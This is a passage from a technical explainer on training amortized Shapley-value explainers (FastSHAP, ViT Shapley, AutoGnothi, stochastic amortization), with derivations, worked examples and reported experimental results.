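$$\hat\phi-\phi^*=(\phi^{\text{eff}}-\phi^*)-\frac gd\,\mathbf 1.$$

Both $\phi^{\text{eff}}$ and $\phi^*$ sum to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, so the entries of their difference sum to zero. That makes the difference perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$, and the Pythagorean theorem gives

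$$\|\hat\phi-\phi^*\|^2=\|\phi^{\text{eff}}-\phi^*\|^2+\frac{g^2}{d}.$$

The step projects the raw output onto the plane of all attributions with the correct total. The exact Shapley values lie on that plane, so the squared error falls by exactly $g^2/d$, which is $0.0225/3=0.0075$ in the example.

The proof applies to the squared error summed over all features, so the error for a single feature can still grow. In the example, the attribution for month of birth, which has no effect on the prediction, moves from 0.05 to 0.10. The sum of absolute errors can also grow. If one of three attributions is 0.3 too low and the other two are correct, normalization leaves the first 0.2 too low and makes each of the others 0.1 too high. The squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.06, but the sum of absolute errors rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

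Normalization guarantees efficiency but none of the other Shapley axioms. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues use the same step in their explainer for vision-language models, and on 32 test inputs the remaining efficiency gap was no larger than rounding error. They also examined five words or image regions that had almost no effect on the model's output and so should have attributions close to zero. On average, these attributions were 0.20 standard deviations from zero, where the standard deviation is taken over all attributions for the same input. KernelSHAP was about as far off, at 0.17.

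Normalizing a new explanation requires $v(D)$, which takes one run of the surrogate on the complete input. A fully masked input contains no information, so $v(\varnothing)$ is the same for every input and can be stored. A normalized explanation therefore requires one run of the explainer and one of the surrogate.

### One training step

The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of $b$ inputs from the training data.
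2. Run the explainer once on each input. Its last layer outputs $d\times K$ numbers, one for each feature and class, so one run covers all $K$ classes.
3. Use the surrogate's values for the complete and the fully masked input to normalize the attributions for each class.
4. Draw coalitions for each input. To draw one, choose a size $k$ between 1 and $d-1$ with probability proportional to $1/(k(d-k))$, then choose $k$ features at random. Add the complement of each coalition, which contains exactly the features that the first one leaves out. This gives $m$ coalitions per input.
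5. Run the surrogate on the $m$ masked versions of each input. Each run gives the values for all classes.
6. For every input, coalition and class, add up the attributions of the coalition's members, compare the sum with $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$ and square the difference. The loss is the average of these $b\times m\times K$ squares.
7. Adjust the explainer's weights by gradient descent. The surrogate does not change.

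In their experiments on tabular data, Jethani and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever the loss on held-out data had not improved for three passes through the training set, and stopped training after ten passes without improvement.

Suppose that in the income example, step 4 draws the coalition $\{1,2\}$ and adds its complement $\{3\}$. The normalized prediction is $(0.35,\,0.25,\,0.10)$.

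| Coalition | $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$ | Sum of attributions | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$ | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $\{3\}$ | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

The loss on this pair is 0.01. The exact Shapley values fit both coalitions perfectly, so the loss comes entirely from the explainer's error. Gradient descent raises the attributions of features 1 and 2 and lowers that of feature 3. This moves the attributions of features 1 and 3 toward their exact values, but it moves feature 2's attribution away from a value that was already correct, and later steps have to move it back.

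### Reducing the noise in the gradient

Other coalitions can be misleading on their own. For $\{1\}$, the value to match is 0.3, so the prediction of 0.35 has a squared error of 0.0025, while the exact Shapley value of 0.45 has a squared error of 0.0225. A training step on this coalition alone would therefore move the prediction for feature 1 further from its exact value. But the average squared error over all coalitions is lower for the exact values (0.015) than for the prediction (about 0.022).

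Jethani and colleagues warn that with one input, one class and one coalition per step, this noise can be strong enough to prevent good training. The algorithm reduces it in four ways: minibatches, several coalitions per input, pairing, and computing the loss for all classes together. Computing the loss for all classes removes the randomness of drawing a class and adds little computation, because each network run gives the results for every class anyway.

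Drawing more coalitions per input reduces only the gradient noise that comes from drawing coalitions. The noise from drawing inputs shrinks only with the number of inputs $b$, so a large number of coalitions cannot fully make up for a small minibatch. The paper's claim that using $b$ inputs with $m$ independent coalitions per input reduces the gradient's variance by a factor of $mb$ is therefore too optimistic, because the $m$ coalitions for an input all share that input.

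Pairing relies on a cancellation. A coalition and its complement have the same KernelSHAP weight, so adding complements does not change how often each coalition appears on average. Let $r(S)$ be the difference between $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$ and the sum of the attributions in $S$, as in the table above. With normalization built into the network, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the raw output of feature $i$ is

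$$-2\,r(S)\Bigl(1-\frac{|S|}{d}\Bigr)\ \text{if } i\in S,\qquad 2\,r(S)\,\frac{|S|}{d}\ \text{if } i\notin S.$$

The factors that multiply $r$ for the complement are the same numbers with opposite signs, so the combined gradient of a pair depends only on $r(S)-r(D\setminus S)$.

If an explainer already outputs the exact values $(0.45,\,0.25,\,0)$, then $r=0.3-0.45=-0.15$ for the coalition $\{1\}$, so a step on this coalition alone would move the explainer away from these values. For the complement $\{2,3\}$, $r$ is also $0.1-0.25=-0.15$. The two gradients cancel, so the explainer does not change. The same happens for the other two pairs.

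The noise cancels completely in any game whose features interact at most in pairs. Under the same condition, permutation sampling needs only one order and its reverse to give exact Shapley values. Some noise remains if there are interactions among three or more features.

Jethani and colleagues support pairing with experiments but do not prove that it reduces the variance of FastSHAP's gradients. The closest proofs are for KernelSHAP. Covert and Lee proved that pairing lowers the variance of an unbiased version of KernelSHAP for games that meet a certain condition, even after accounting for the additional evaluations of $v$. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved that pairing also benefits the ordinary version.

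### Which parts of the method matter

Jethani and colleagues tested the efficiency step by training explainers with and without it. They also tried a softer alternative, which adds the penalty

$$\gamma\Bigl(v(D)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i=1}^d\hat\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

to the loss. This discourages a gap without ruling it out. For any finite $\gamma$, the best fit still has the wrong total. In the income example, where the total should be 0.70, it is 0.52 without a penalty, about 0.57 with $\gamma=0.1$ and 0.695 with $\gamma=10$. The constraint holds exactly only in the limit of infinite $\gamma$, and very large values make gradient descent ineffective.

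The table shows the average distance between the explainer's output and the converged KernelSHAP values. L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L1 is the sum of absolute errors. The census data have 12 features, and the bankruptcy data have 96.

| Normalization | Penalty ($\gamma=0.1$) | Census L2 | Census L1 | Bankruptcy L2 | Bankruptcy L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and at inference | no | 0.0229 | 0.0863 | 0.0295 | 0.2436 |
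| In training and at inference | yes | 0.0261 | 0.0971 | 0.0320 | 0.2740 |
| Only at inference | no | 0.0406 | 0.1512 | 0.0407 | 0.3450 |
| Only at inference | yes | 0.0452 | 0.1671 | 0.0473 | 0.4471 |
| None | no | 0.0501 | 0.1933 | 0.0408 | 0.3474 |
| None | yes | 0.0513 | 0.1926 | 0.0474 | 0.4490 |

On the census data, normalization during training cut the L2 error by more than half, from 0.0501 to 0.0229, while normalizing only at inference reduced it by about a fifth. On the bankruptcy data, normalization during training reduced the L2 error by 28%, but normalizing only at inference made almost no difference. The correction at inference removes only $g^2/d$ from the squared error, which is very little when $d=96$ unless the gap $g$ is large.

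In theory, normalizing during training should give the same result as normalizing only at inference. The best unconstrained fit differs from the Shapley values only by the same shift in every attribution, and normalizing at inference removes that shift. In the income example, normalization turns $(0.39,\,0.19,\,-0.06)$ into $(0.45,\,0.25,\,0)$. The advantage of normalizing earlier must therefore come from imperfect training.

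A likely explanation is that the unnormalized loss is much more sensitive to errors in the total of the predicted values than to errors in how that total is divided among the features. With 12 features, an error spread evenly over all of them raises the loss about 25 times as much as an equally large error that only moves credit between features. With 96 features, the ratio is about 400. Gradient descent therefore mostly corrects the total. Normalization sets the total to its correct value, so training only has to correct the division.

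This would also explain why the penalty did not help. Without normalization in training, the penalty adds more weight to the total. With normalization, it constrains the raw total, which has no effect on the final attributions. However, the researchers report only one value of $\gamma$ and no variation between training runs, so differences as small as 0.0501 versus 0.0513 mean little.

The FastSHAP paper varied the number of coalitions per input up to about 64 on four tabular datasets. More coalitions generally gave lower errors, and pairing helped whenever there was more than one. The main tabular experiments used pairing, 32 to 64 coalitions, normalization throughout and no penalty. The comparison does not hold computation fixed, since doubling the number of coalitions doubles the number of surrogate runs per step. Zhang and colleagues, who trained a related explainer by regression onto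 sampled estimates, also found that each additional coalition helped less than the one before, and that pairing improved accuracy in most cases.

On images, Jethani and colleagues used neither normalization nor a penalty, and saw no harm to explanation quality. However, they tested the explanations by ranking the parts of an image by attribution, and the ranking stays the same if every attribution shifts by the same amount. Their tests therefore could not have detected such a shift, which is the main error that the missing constraint causes. Normalization is advisable when the actual values matter, for instance when adding up the contributions of several regions.

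### Limited memory and reused coalitions

FastSHAP needs both the surrogate and the explainer in memory during training, and with language models this can force a very small minibatch. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to train FastSHAP with BERT, a pretrained language model, as the explainer. Memory allowed only one input per step, with 32 coalitions. Training was unstable, and after an extensive search the researchers settled on a very low learning rate and 30 passes through the data, which took three days on one A100 GPU. They were comparing FastSHAP with their own method, but the result is plausible because training on one input per step involves no averaging over inputs.

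The same researchers argue that 32 coalitions per input amount to teaching the explainer to copy KernelSHAP estimates from 32 samples, which are unreliable. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues proved when this is true. Suppose training uses the same fixed set of coalitions for an input every time, and let $\tilde\phi$ be the KernelSHAP estimate from that set. For every prediction $\phi$ that satisfies efficiency, the loss on the set is

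$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\mathcal L(\tilde\phi)+(\phi-\tilde\phi)^\top\hat A\,(\phi-\tilde\phi),$$

where $\hat A$ is the same matrix as in the KernelSHAP formula. The first term is a constant, so training can only reduce the distance to $\tilde\phi$, including its sampling error.

FastSHAP draws new coalitions at every step, so over 30 passes it would use up to 960 of them for each input. A small $m$ makes training noisier, but the expected loss still has its minimum at the exact Shapley values. Each new coalition requires another evaluation of $v$, which is why Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues chose stored estimates instead.

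### The same loss in other games

The derivation doesn't require the players to be input features. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) uses the loss and the normalization to measure how much each training example contributes to a model's prediction. The players are the training examples, and $v(S)$ is the confidence of a model trained only on the examples in $S$. Computing each $v(S)$ then requires training a new model instead of running a surrogate once, and much of the paper is about reducing the computation needed for this training. *FW-Shapley* generalizes the method to weighted Shapley values.

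*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses an amortized loss with efficiency built in to compare different ways of removing features. The training procedure is the same for each way, so differences between the explanations are less likely to come from the estimation algorithm.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the loss so that it no longer needs a surrogate. In the experiments there, training the surrogates seemed to take about as much computation as training the explainers. The modified loss replaces $v(S)$ with a single random sample $u$ whose average is $v(S)$. For marginal removal, for example, one could fill in the missing features from one random row of the data and run the explained model once. If $a$ is the sum that the explainer predicts for the coalition, then

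$$\mathbb E\bigl[(u-a)^2\bigr]=(v(S)-a)^2+\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

The variance of $u$ does not depend on the explainer, so the exact Shapley values still minimize the loss. Each step is noisier, but in the reported experiments this version halved the total training time. It also removed the surrogate's errors from the attributions.

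## ViT Shapley, an explainer for vision transformers

Covert and colleagues adapted the FastSHAP loss to vision transformers in 2022 and named the result ViT Shapley. The features are the 196 patches of an image, each 16 by 16 pixels. The fine-tuned surrogate with attention masking supplies $v(S)$, and the explainer is itself a vision transformer. The paper also has a theorem linking the training loss to the error in the attributions.

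### Turning a classifier into an explainer

A vision transformer classifier outputs one probability per class, while an explainer must output one number per class for every patch. Covert and colleagues therefore replaced the classification layer with an extra self-attention block, which lets the patches exchange information, and three fully connected layers, which convert each patch's token into one attribution per class. One forward pass produces 1,960 attributions for the ten classes of ImageNette and 7,252 for the 37 breeds in the pet dataset. The class token corresponds to no patch, so the explainer discards its output, but keeping the token improved the results, probably because the pretrained layers had learned to use it.

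A tanh function limits the raw attributions to between −1 and 1, which helped to stabilize training. The correct Shapley values always fall within this range because each is an average of changes in a probability. Additive efficient normalization then adjusts the attributions so that they sum to the correct total, as in FastSHAP.

Each training step uses 64 images with 32 coalitions per image, so the surrogate evaluates 2,048 masked images. Over 100 passes through the data, the explainer trains on 3,200 coalitions for each image. The researchers also crop, flip and recolor the images at random. The coalition loss makes this easy because the surrogate can compute $v(S)$ for any altered image, whereas a stored Shapley estimate would apply only to the original.

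### Which starting weights work best

The explainer's backbone (all the layers before the new ones) can start with random weights or with the weights of the original classifier, the surrogate or a network pretrained on another task. Starting from the surrogate gave the best results. Covert and colleagues also compared several designs on ImageNette, including a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs a map with the same layout as the image. The table shows the coalition loss on images not used for training.

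| Explainer | Backbone | Extra attention block | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer | frozen | no | 4.332 | 4.351 |
| Pretrained transformer | trained | no | 4.331 | 4.351 |
| Pretrained transformer | frozen | yes | 4.319 | 4.339 |
| Pretrained transformer | trained | yes | 4.309 | 4.318 |
| Transformer from random weights | trained | not stated | 4.331 | 4.341 |
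| U-Net | trained | not stated | 4.332 | 4.338 |

Pretrained explainers had a clearly lower test loss than the transformer that started from random weights only when they had both the extra attention block and a trainable backbone. Without the block, their loss was higher than that transformer's. With the block but a frozen backbone, it was about the same. Pretraining alone may not be enough because the classifier's last layers prepare information for the class token, so the patch tokens need more processing before they can yield attributions.

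The differences are tiny relative to a loss above 4, but even a perfect explainer would have a positive loss. The scale of the losses is also unclear. An explainer that gave every patch an equal share of the total would have an average squared error of at most 1 on a probability scale, so the reported losses must include some scaling factor. The researchers do not report how much the losses vary between training runs.

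### How the loss determines the error

Let $\phi$ be the explainer's prediction for one input and class, and $\phi^*$ the exact Shapley values of the surrogate's game. The excess loss is the explainer's loss $\mathcal L$ minus $\mathcal L^*$, the loss of the exact values. The harmonic number $H_{d-1}$ is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$.

Covert and colleagues first proved a lemma: for a single input and class, the loss is strongly convex in $\phi$ with constant $1/H_{d-1}$. This means that the loss curves upward at least that strongly in every direction, so there is only one best prediction, and a prediction far from it cannot have nearly the same loss. From this they derived their main theorem. For an explainer that satisfies efficiency,

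$$\mathbb E\,\|\phi-\phi^*\|\;\le\;\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)},$$

where the expectation is over inputs and classes. If training brings the excess loss to zero, the error therefore goes to zero as well. *FW-Shapley* extends the argument to weighted Shapley values.

For a single input and class, the relationship is actually an equality. To see this, let $e=\phi-\phi^*$ be the error and $e(S)$ the sum of its entries over the members of $S$. Let $r(S)$ be the part of $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$ that the exact Shapley values fail to fit. The loss is then

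$$\mathbb E_S\bigl[(r(S)-e(S))^2\bigr]=\mathbb E_S[r(S)^2]-2\,\mathbb E_S[r(S)\,e(S)]+\mathbb E_S[e(S)^2].$$

The first term is the loss of the exact values. The second term is zero. $\phi^*$ has the lowest loss of all predictions with the correct total, and moving from it in the direction of $e$ keeps that total, so the slope of the loss at $\phi^*$ in this direction is zero. The excess loss is therefore $\mathbb E_S[e(S)^2]$.

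The symmetry of the KernelSHAP weights makes this term simple. The weights depend only on a coalition's size, so every feature has the same probability $b$ of being in a sampled coalition, and every pair of features has the same probability $c$ of both being in it. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb E_S[e(S)^2]=b\sum_i e_i^2+c\sum_{i\ne j}e_ie_j=(b-c)\sum_i e_i^2+c\Bigl(\sum_i e_i\Bigr)^2.$$

Both $\phi$ and $\phi^*$ satisfy efficiency, so their totals are equal and the last sum is zero. Covert and colleagues calculated that $b-c=1/(2H_{d-1})$. Hence

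$$\|\phi-\phi^*\|^2=2H_{d-1}\,\bigl[\mathcal L(\phi)-\mathcal L(\phi^*)\bigr].$$

The paper's proof uses only the smallest curvature of the loss, so it yields an inequality. By symmetry, the curvature is the same in every direction that leaves the total unchanged.

The harmonic number also determines the probability that a sampled coalition contains exactly one of two given features, which is $2(b-c)=1/H_{d-1}$. Only these coalitions show how to divide credit between the two. With 196 patches, they make up about 17% of the sample, because many coalitions are so small or so large that they contain neither patch or both.

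The equality holds in the three-feature income example, where $H_2=1+\tfrac12=1.5$ and the factor is 3. The loss is 0.015 for the exact values $(0.45,\,0.25,\,0)$ and 0.02167 for the prediction $(0.35,\,0.25,\,0.10)$. Three times the difference of 0.00667 is 0.020, the squared error calculated earlier for this prediction. For 196 patches, $H_{195}$ is about 5.85 and the factor is about 11.7.

The equality still holds when the squared errors are averaged over many inputs. But the theorem bounds the average distance, which is at most the square root of the average squared distance. The two are equal only if the explainer is equally wrong on every input. If it is off by a distance of 1 on one input in a hundred and exactly right on the rest, the average distance is 0.01, but the theorem's bound is 0.1. A low bound therefore limits the average error, but the explainer can still be far off on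 a few images.

### Why the training loss alone does not reveal the error

To calculate the error from the equality, one needs $\mathcal L^*$, which is unknown and is positive whenever features interact.

In the income example, someone who knew only that the loss was 0.02167 and that $\mathcal L^*$ cannot be negative could conclude that the squared error is at most $3\times0.02167=0.065$. The actual error is less than a third of that. Even for a perfect explainer, the bound calculated this way would be 0.045. One could estimate $\mathcal L^*$ by computing near-exact Shapley values for some test images, but one could also use those values to measure the explainer's error directly. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is unappealing as a measure of accuracy because it is loose and the minimum is unknown.

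The loss is much more useful for comparing two explainers of the same surrogate. The unknown minimum cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb E\,\|\phi_A-\phi^*\|^2-\mathbb E\,\|\phi_B-\phi^*\|^2=2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal L_A-\mathcal L_B).$$

The explainer with the lower expected loss therefore also has the lower mean squared error. This justifies choosing the architecture and learning rate by validation loss, as Covert and colleagues did with a fixed set of images and coalitions. It also means that the small differences in the table of designs reflect real differences in accuracy if they exceed sampling noise. Losses can't be compared this way across surrogates, because each surrogate defines its own game with its own minimum loss.

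### Does the link weaken with more features?

In later work on stochastic amortization, Covert and colleagues argued that minimizing the coalition loss may reduce the error less effectively as the number of features grows, because the convexity constant $1/H_{d-1}$ shrinks toward zero. They also warned that bounds of this kind can be loose. Regression onto unbiased Shapley estimates avoids the problem, because its excess loss equals the mean squared error with no extra factor.

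The constant shrinks very slowly as the number of features grows. The factor $2H_{d-1}$ is 6.0 for 12 features, 11.7 for 196, 15.0 for 1,000 and 28.8 for a million. A given excess loss therefore represents only about twice as much squared error for an image with 196 features as for a small census table with 12. The bound isn't loose either if the explainer satisfies efficiency, because the equality is exact for any number of features.

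A more serious difficulty is that the attributions get smaller. Suppose the attributions for an image's patches sum to 0.9, an average of about 0.0046 per patch. If every attribution is off by that much, the explanation is nearly useless, yet the squared error summed over the patches is only 0.0041 and the excess loss only 0.00035. A minimum loss of 0.01 would be 28 times this excess. Training then depends on a small improvement in a noisy loss that is mostly unavoidable. The harmonic factor accounts for little of this difficulty.

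Covert and colleagues compared the coalition loss with regression onto noisy estimates on ImageNette, using 196 patches and the same amount of computation for each. Despite the difficulty, the coalition loss was about as accurate as regression. It may still fall behind with thousands of features.

### Explainers that share the classifier's layers

ViT Shapley needs a second full-sized transformer for the explanations, although the classifier has already extracted much of the same information from the image. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) describes AutoGnothi, which reuses the classifier's layers. The classifier stays frozen, and a narrow side network runs alongside it. Each block of the side network reads the output of the corresponding classifier block. A standard ViT-Base model represents each token with 768 numbers, while the side network for ImageNette uses 96.

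The researchers first train one side network as the surrogate on masked images, then train a second as the explainer with the coalition loss. Gradients flow only through the side network, so training does not have to store the values needed for a backward pass through the classifier. The table compares AutoGnothi with ViT Shapley for ViT-Base on ImageNette. The first two rows cover training the explainer, and the last three cover producing both a prediction and an explanation.

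| | ViT Shapley | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 104.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Training memory, one image at a time | 1,600 MB | 367 MB |
| Operations | 74.9 billion | 34.7 billion |
| Time | 94.9 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Total parameters | 190.5 million | 88.2 million |

The time saved ranged from 22% for the smallest vision transformer to 44% for ViT-Base, and was 29% for the language model BERT. Training time probably falls by less than memory use, because every masked image still has to pass through the whole frozen classifier to compute $v(S)$.

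The parameter totals include only the classifier and the explainer, not the surrogate that normalization requires. For ViT Shapley, the surrogate is a third full-sized network. AutoGnothi can reuse the classifier's features for the unmasked image and would need only another narrow side network, so its advantage for normalized explanations may be greater than the table shows.

The savings did not noticeably reduce explanation quality in removal tests, which add or delete patches in order of their attributions. These tests check only the ranking of the patches, not their attribution values. The error theorem bounds the explainer's error in terms of its excess loss. *Gnothi Seauton* cites it as a guarantee that a side network can match a fully trained explainer, but whether so small a network can reach a low loss has to be tested empirically.

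A simpler design keeps the classifier frozen and trains only new output layers. In the AutoGnothi experiments, this did not affect predictions, but the explanations scored close to a random ranking of the patches. The researchers attribute this to the small number of trainable parameters, but by their counts the new layers have about 19 million, eight times as many as the side network. A likelier reason is that the output layers receive only the classifier's final features, while the side network takes input from every block. This would fit the earlier ablation, in which freezing the backbone raised the loss.

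Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues explain vision-language models with a small transformer that takes hidden states from only the middle layer of the frozen model and outputs one score per token. The transformer also receives a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the one it would give based on the text alone. An explanation therefore takes two runs of the large model and one of the small transformer.

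The alternative to freezing is to train the classifier and the explainer together. The AutoGnothi paper tested this with a shared backbone and separate output layers. Classification accuracy fell by 4.0%, the explanations were again much worse, and the gradients of the two tasks often conflicted. The paper also points out that if training changes the classifier, the explanations no longer describe the original model.

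Joint training does not always reduce accuracy. In *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, Fan, Yang and Ma (2025) trained a single ViT-Base whose patch outputs serve as the attributions and add up to the class score. It reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.0% for the standard model, and used the same computation per image. The network also processes the masked images itself, so it needs no surrogate.

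Fan and colleagues criticize ViT Shapley for explaining its surrogate instead of the original classifier. This criticism also applies to AutoGnothi, but Fan and colleagues' own method cannot explain an existing classifier without retraining it. Joint training may also lower the coalition loss by making the network more additive, which reduces $\mathcal L^*$ and makes the model easier to explain.

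*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes a way to add explanations to a classifier by editing its weights. Task arithmetic takes the change in weights that gave one model an ability and adds it to another model. The edited transformer outputs patch attributions in a single pass. Their accuracy is hard to judge because the reference explanations were noisy. With 500 samples on the same model, KernelSHAP typically matched the reference on only three or four of its ten highest-ranked patches.

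## Training on noisy Shapley estimates

Stochastic amortization trains an explainer by ordinary regression. Each training input gets one quick Shapley estimate as its label, such as a KernelSHAP run on 512 coalitions, and the explainer learns to predict the labels by minimizing squared error. Covert and colleagues developed the method in 2024. Researchers who used earlier regression approaches had recommended exact or nearly exact labels, which can take orders of magnitude more computation.

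Suppose the labels in the income example come from permutation sampling with a single random order. If education comes before weekly hours in that order, the label is $(0.30,\,0.40,\,0)$, and otherwise it is $(0.60,\,0.10,\,0)$. Both labels are far from the exact values, but they are equally likely and their average is exactly $(0.45,\,0.25,\,0)$. Among many people with nearly the same record, about half get each label. A network that gives all these people nearly the same output has the lowest squared error when it predicts the average.

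### Why unbiased noise leaves the optimum unchanged

For an input $x$, let $\phi$ be the explainer's output, $\phi^*$ the exact Shapley values and $\tilde\phi$ the noisy label. Write $\bar\phi=\mathbb E[\tilde\phi\mid x]$ for the average label that the sampler would give this input over many runs. Then

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\|\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2\mid x\bigr]=\|\phi-\bar\phi\|^2+\mathbb E\bigl[\|\tilde\phi-\bar\phi\|^2\mid x\bigr].$$

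Expanding the square also produces a cross term, which is zero because the label's deviation from its mean averages to zero. Averaged over inputs, the noisy loss $\tilde{\mathcal L}$ is therefore the explainer's squared error relative to the labels' mean plus the label variance $N$, which does not depend on the explainer. If the sampler is unbiased, $\bar\phi=\phi^*$, so the exact Shapley values minimize the loss.

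In the income example, each label differs from the mean by 0.15 on two features, so $N=0.15^2+0.15^2=0.045$. The prediction $(0.35,\,0.25,\,0.10)$ has a squared distance of 0.035 from one label and 0.095 from the other. The average is 0.065, which equals the prediction's true squared error of 0.020 plus $N$.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar proof but assume that the noise is independent of the input. This assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, since sampled estimates vary more for some inputs than for others. The derivation above requires only that the noise average to zero for each input.

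Like the coalition loss, the noisy loss stays positive for a perfect explainer, but its minimum is easy to estimate by giving some held-out inputs two independent labels each. The average squared difference between the two labels is $2N$, and subtracting $N$ from the validation loss leaves the squared error relative to the expected label. When the noise is much larger than this error, an accurate estimate needs many held-out inputs, because it is the difference between two large, nearly equal numbers.

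The decomposition also assumes that the explainer's output does not depend on the noise in the label it is compared with. This is true for held-out inputs, but a large network can memorize the noise in its training labels and push the training loss below $N$ without becoming more accurate. Covert and colleagues therefore computed the validation loss from separate estimates on other images, and kept the version of the explainer with the lowest validation loss.

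### What bias does to the error

Let $B$ be the squared bias, $\|\bar\phi-\phi^*\|^2$ averaged over inputs, and let $\mathcal L$ be the explainer's true mean squared error. Covert and colleagues proved that

$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal L}-N}-\sqrt B\Bigr)^2\le\mathcal L\le\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal L}-N}+\sqrt B\Bigr)^2.$$

For a single input, the explainer's true error is the distance between its output and the exact Shapley values. Training reveals the distance between the output and the labels' mean, and the bias is the distance between that mean and the exact values. By the triangle inequality, the true error is at most the sum of these two distances and at least their difference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality extends these bounds to averages over inputs.

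Suppose the noisy loss is 0.05 and the label variance is 0.04. The explainer's squared error relative to the labels' mean is then 0.01, which is also its true error if the labels are unbiased. If the labels instead have a squared bias of 0.01, the explainer and the true Shapley values are each 0.1 from the labels' mean, so the true error lies between 0 and $0.2^2=0.04$. It is 0 if the explainer's deviation from the labels' mean cancels the bias, and 0.04 if the two point in the same direction. Further training would lower the noisy loss toward 0.04 and bring the true error to 0.01, the squared bias, which more training or data would not remove.

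Training labels therefore call for a different kind of estimator than a single explanation does. A user who needs one explanation cares about the total squared error, $B+N$. *ShaplEIG* (2026) notes that people commonly accept some bias in this setting to reduce variance. For example, a hypothetical unbiased sampler with a variance of 0.04 has a total error of 0.04, while a biased one with a variance of 0.01 and a squared bias of 0.01 has a total error of 0.02. The biased sampler is better for a single explanation but worse for labels, because an explainer trained on its labels can at best reach an error of 0.01, while one trained on the unbiased sampler's labels can in principle reach zero.

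KernelSHAP involves the same trade-off between bias and variance. The ordinary version has negligible bias and significantly lower variance than the strictly unbiased version that Covert and Lee derived, so it remains a reasonable source of labels.

Surrogate error also biases the labels, even when the sampler is unbiased, because it affects every label for an input in the same way.

### How noise slows learning

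Label variance does affect how much training the explainer needs. In the simplest case, every input is the same and the explainer only has to learn one mean. The average of $n$ independent labels has a squared error of $N/n$, so averaging nine single-order labels in the income example would reduce the error from 0.045 to 0.005.

Covert and colleagues proved a more general result for a linear explainer $\phi(x)=\theta x$, assuming that the labels' mean is also a linear function of the input. Training uses stochastic gradient descent with one labeled input per step and a step size that shrinks over time. After $T$ steps, a weighted average $\bar\theta_T$ of the parameters, in which later steps count more, satisfies

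$$\mathbb E\bigl[\tilde{\mathcal L}(\bar\theta_T)\bigr]-N\le\frac{4\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)\,\bigl(N_q+4\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_q)\,D^2\bigr)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\,(T+1)}.$$

Here $\Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ describes how the inputs are spread, $D$ limits the size of the parameters, and $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a matrix. $N_q$ is the label variance and $\Sigma_q$ is the spread of the inputs, both computed with each input weighted by its squared length. Longer inputs get more weight because the gradient multiplies the label's error by the input.

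The left side is the squared error relative to the labels' mean, and its upper bound shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Label noise adds $N_q$ to a term that is present even with exact labels. If $N_q$ is as large as that term, guaranteeing the same error takes twice as many steps, and if it is nine times as large, ten times as many. If the labels are unbiased, the same bound applies to the error relative to the exact Shapley values.

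The theorem assumes a new input and label at every step. In practice, the explainer trains on the same labels in every pass through the data, so extra passes supply no new information about the noise. The proof covers only linear models, but the researchers expect noise to slow the training of neural networks as well.

Sometimes the slowdown is too small to notice. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* tests its loss with single random samples in place of $v(S)$, using an agent that plays a code-breaking game with eight features and 53 states. Over 20 runs, the explainer became as accurate as one trained on exact values of $v(S)$ and converged slightly faster. The paper suggests that the noise may have discouraged overfitting. However, the game is tiny, and the version with noisy targets drew new samples at every step.

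### Three sources of labels on ImageNette

Covert and colleagues tested the role of bias on the ImageNette photographs, with 196 patches per image and the same explainer design as ViT Shapley. Each of the 9,469 training images received one label, computed with permutation sampling, KernelSHAP or SGD-Shapley. The researchers repeated the experiment with different numbers of samples per label. For 100 images, they compared the labels and the explainer's predictions with KernelSHAP values from a million samples, measuring squared error, two kinds of correlation, and how often the signs of the attributions agreed.

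SGD-Shapley addresses the same regression problem as KernelSHAP, but uses gradient descent on sampled coalitions instead of solving it exactly. It eventually converges to the Shapley values, but Chen and colleagues found that its bias is high compared to other estimators.

| Label source | Bias | Explainer compared to its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | none | more accurate |
| KernelSHAP | shrinks with more samples | more accurate |
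| SGD-Shapley | high in practice | less accurate on all four measures |

The explainer trained on KernelSHAP labels had a much lower squared error than the labels themselves, even at the noisiest setting, where each regression estimated 196 values from 512 sampled coalitions. Its predictions were about as accurate as those from running KernelSHAP with tens of times more samples, and training on more accurate labels reduced its error further. Training on permutation sampling estimates gave similar results. Both explainers were also more accurate than the noisy estimates on images outside the training set.

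SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three samplers, so choosing labels by accuracy would have favored it. The researchers had also tuned it carefully, using pairing, several coalitions per gradient and an average over the steps. But the explainer trained on its labels was worse than the labels themselves, and they attribute this to the bias.

Bias alone cannot explain this result, because a perfectly trained explainer would output the labels' mean, whose squared error of $B$ is never more than the labels' own error of $B+N$. The network must therefore have added more error than it removed by averaging out noise. This happens easily when most of the label error is bias, because there is little noise to remove.

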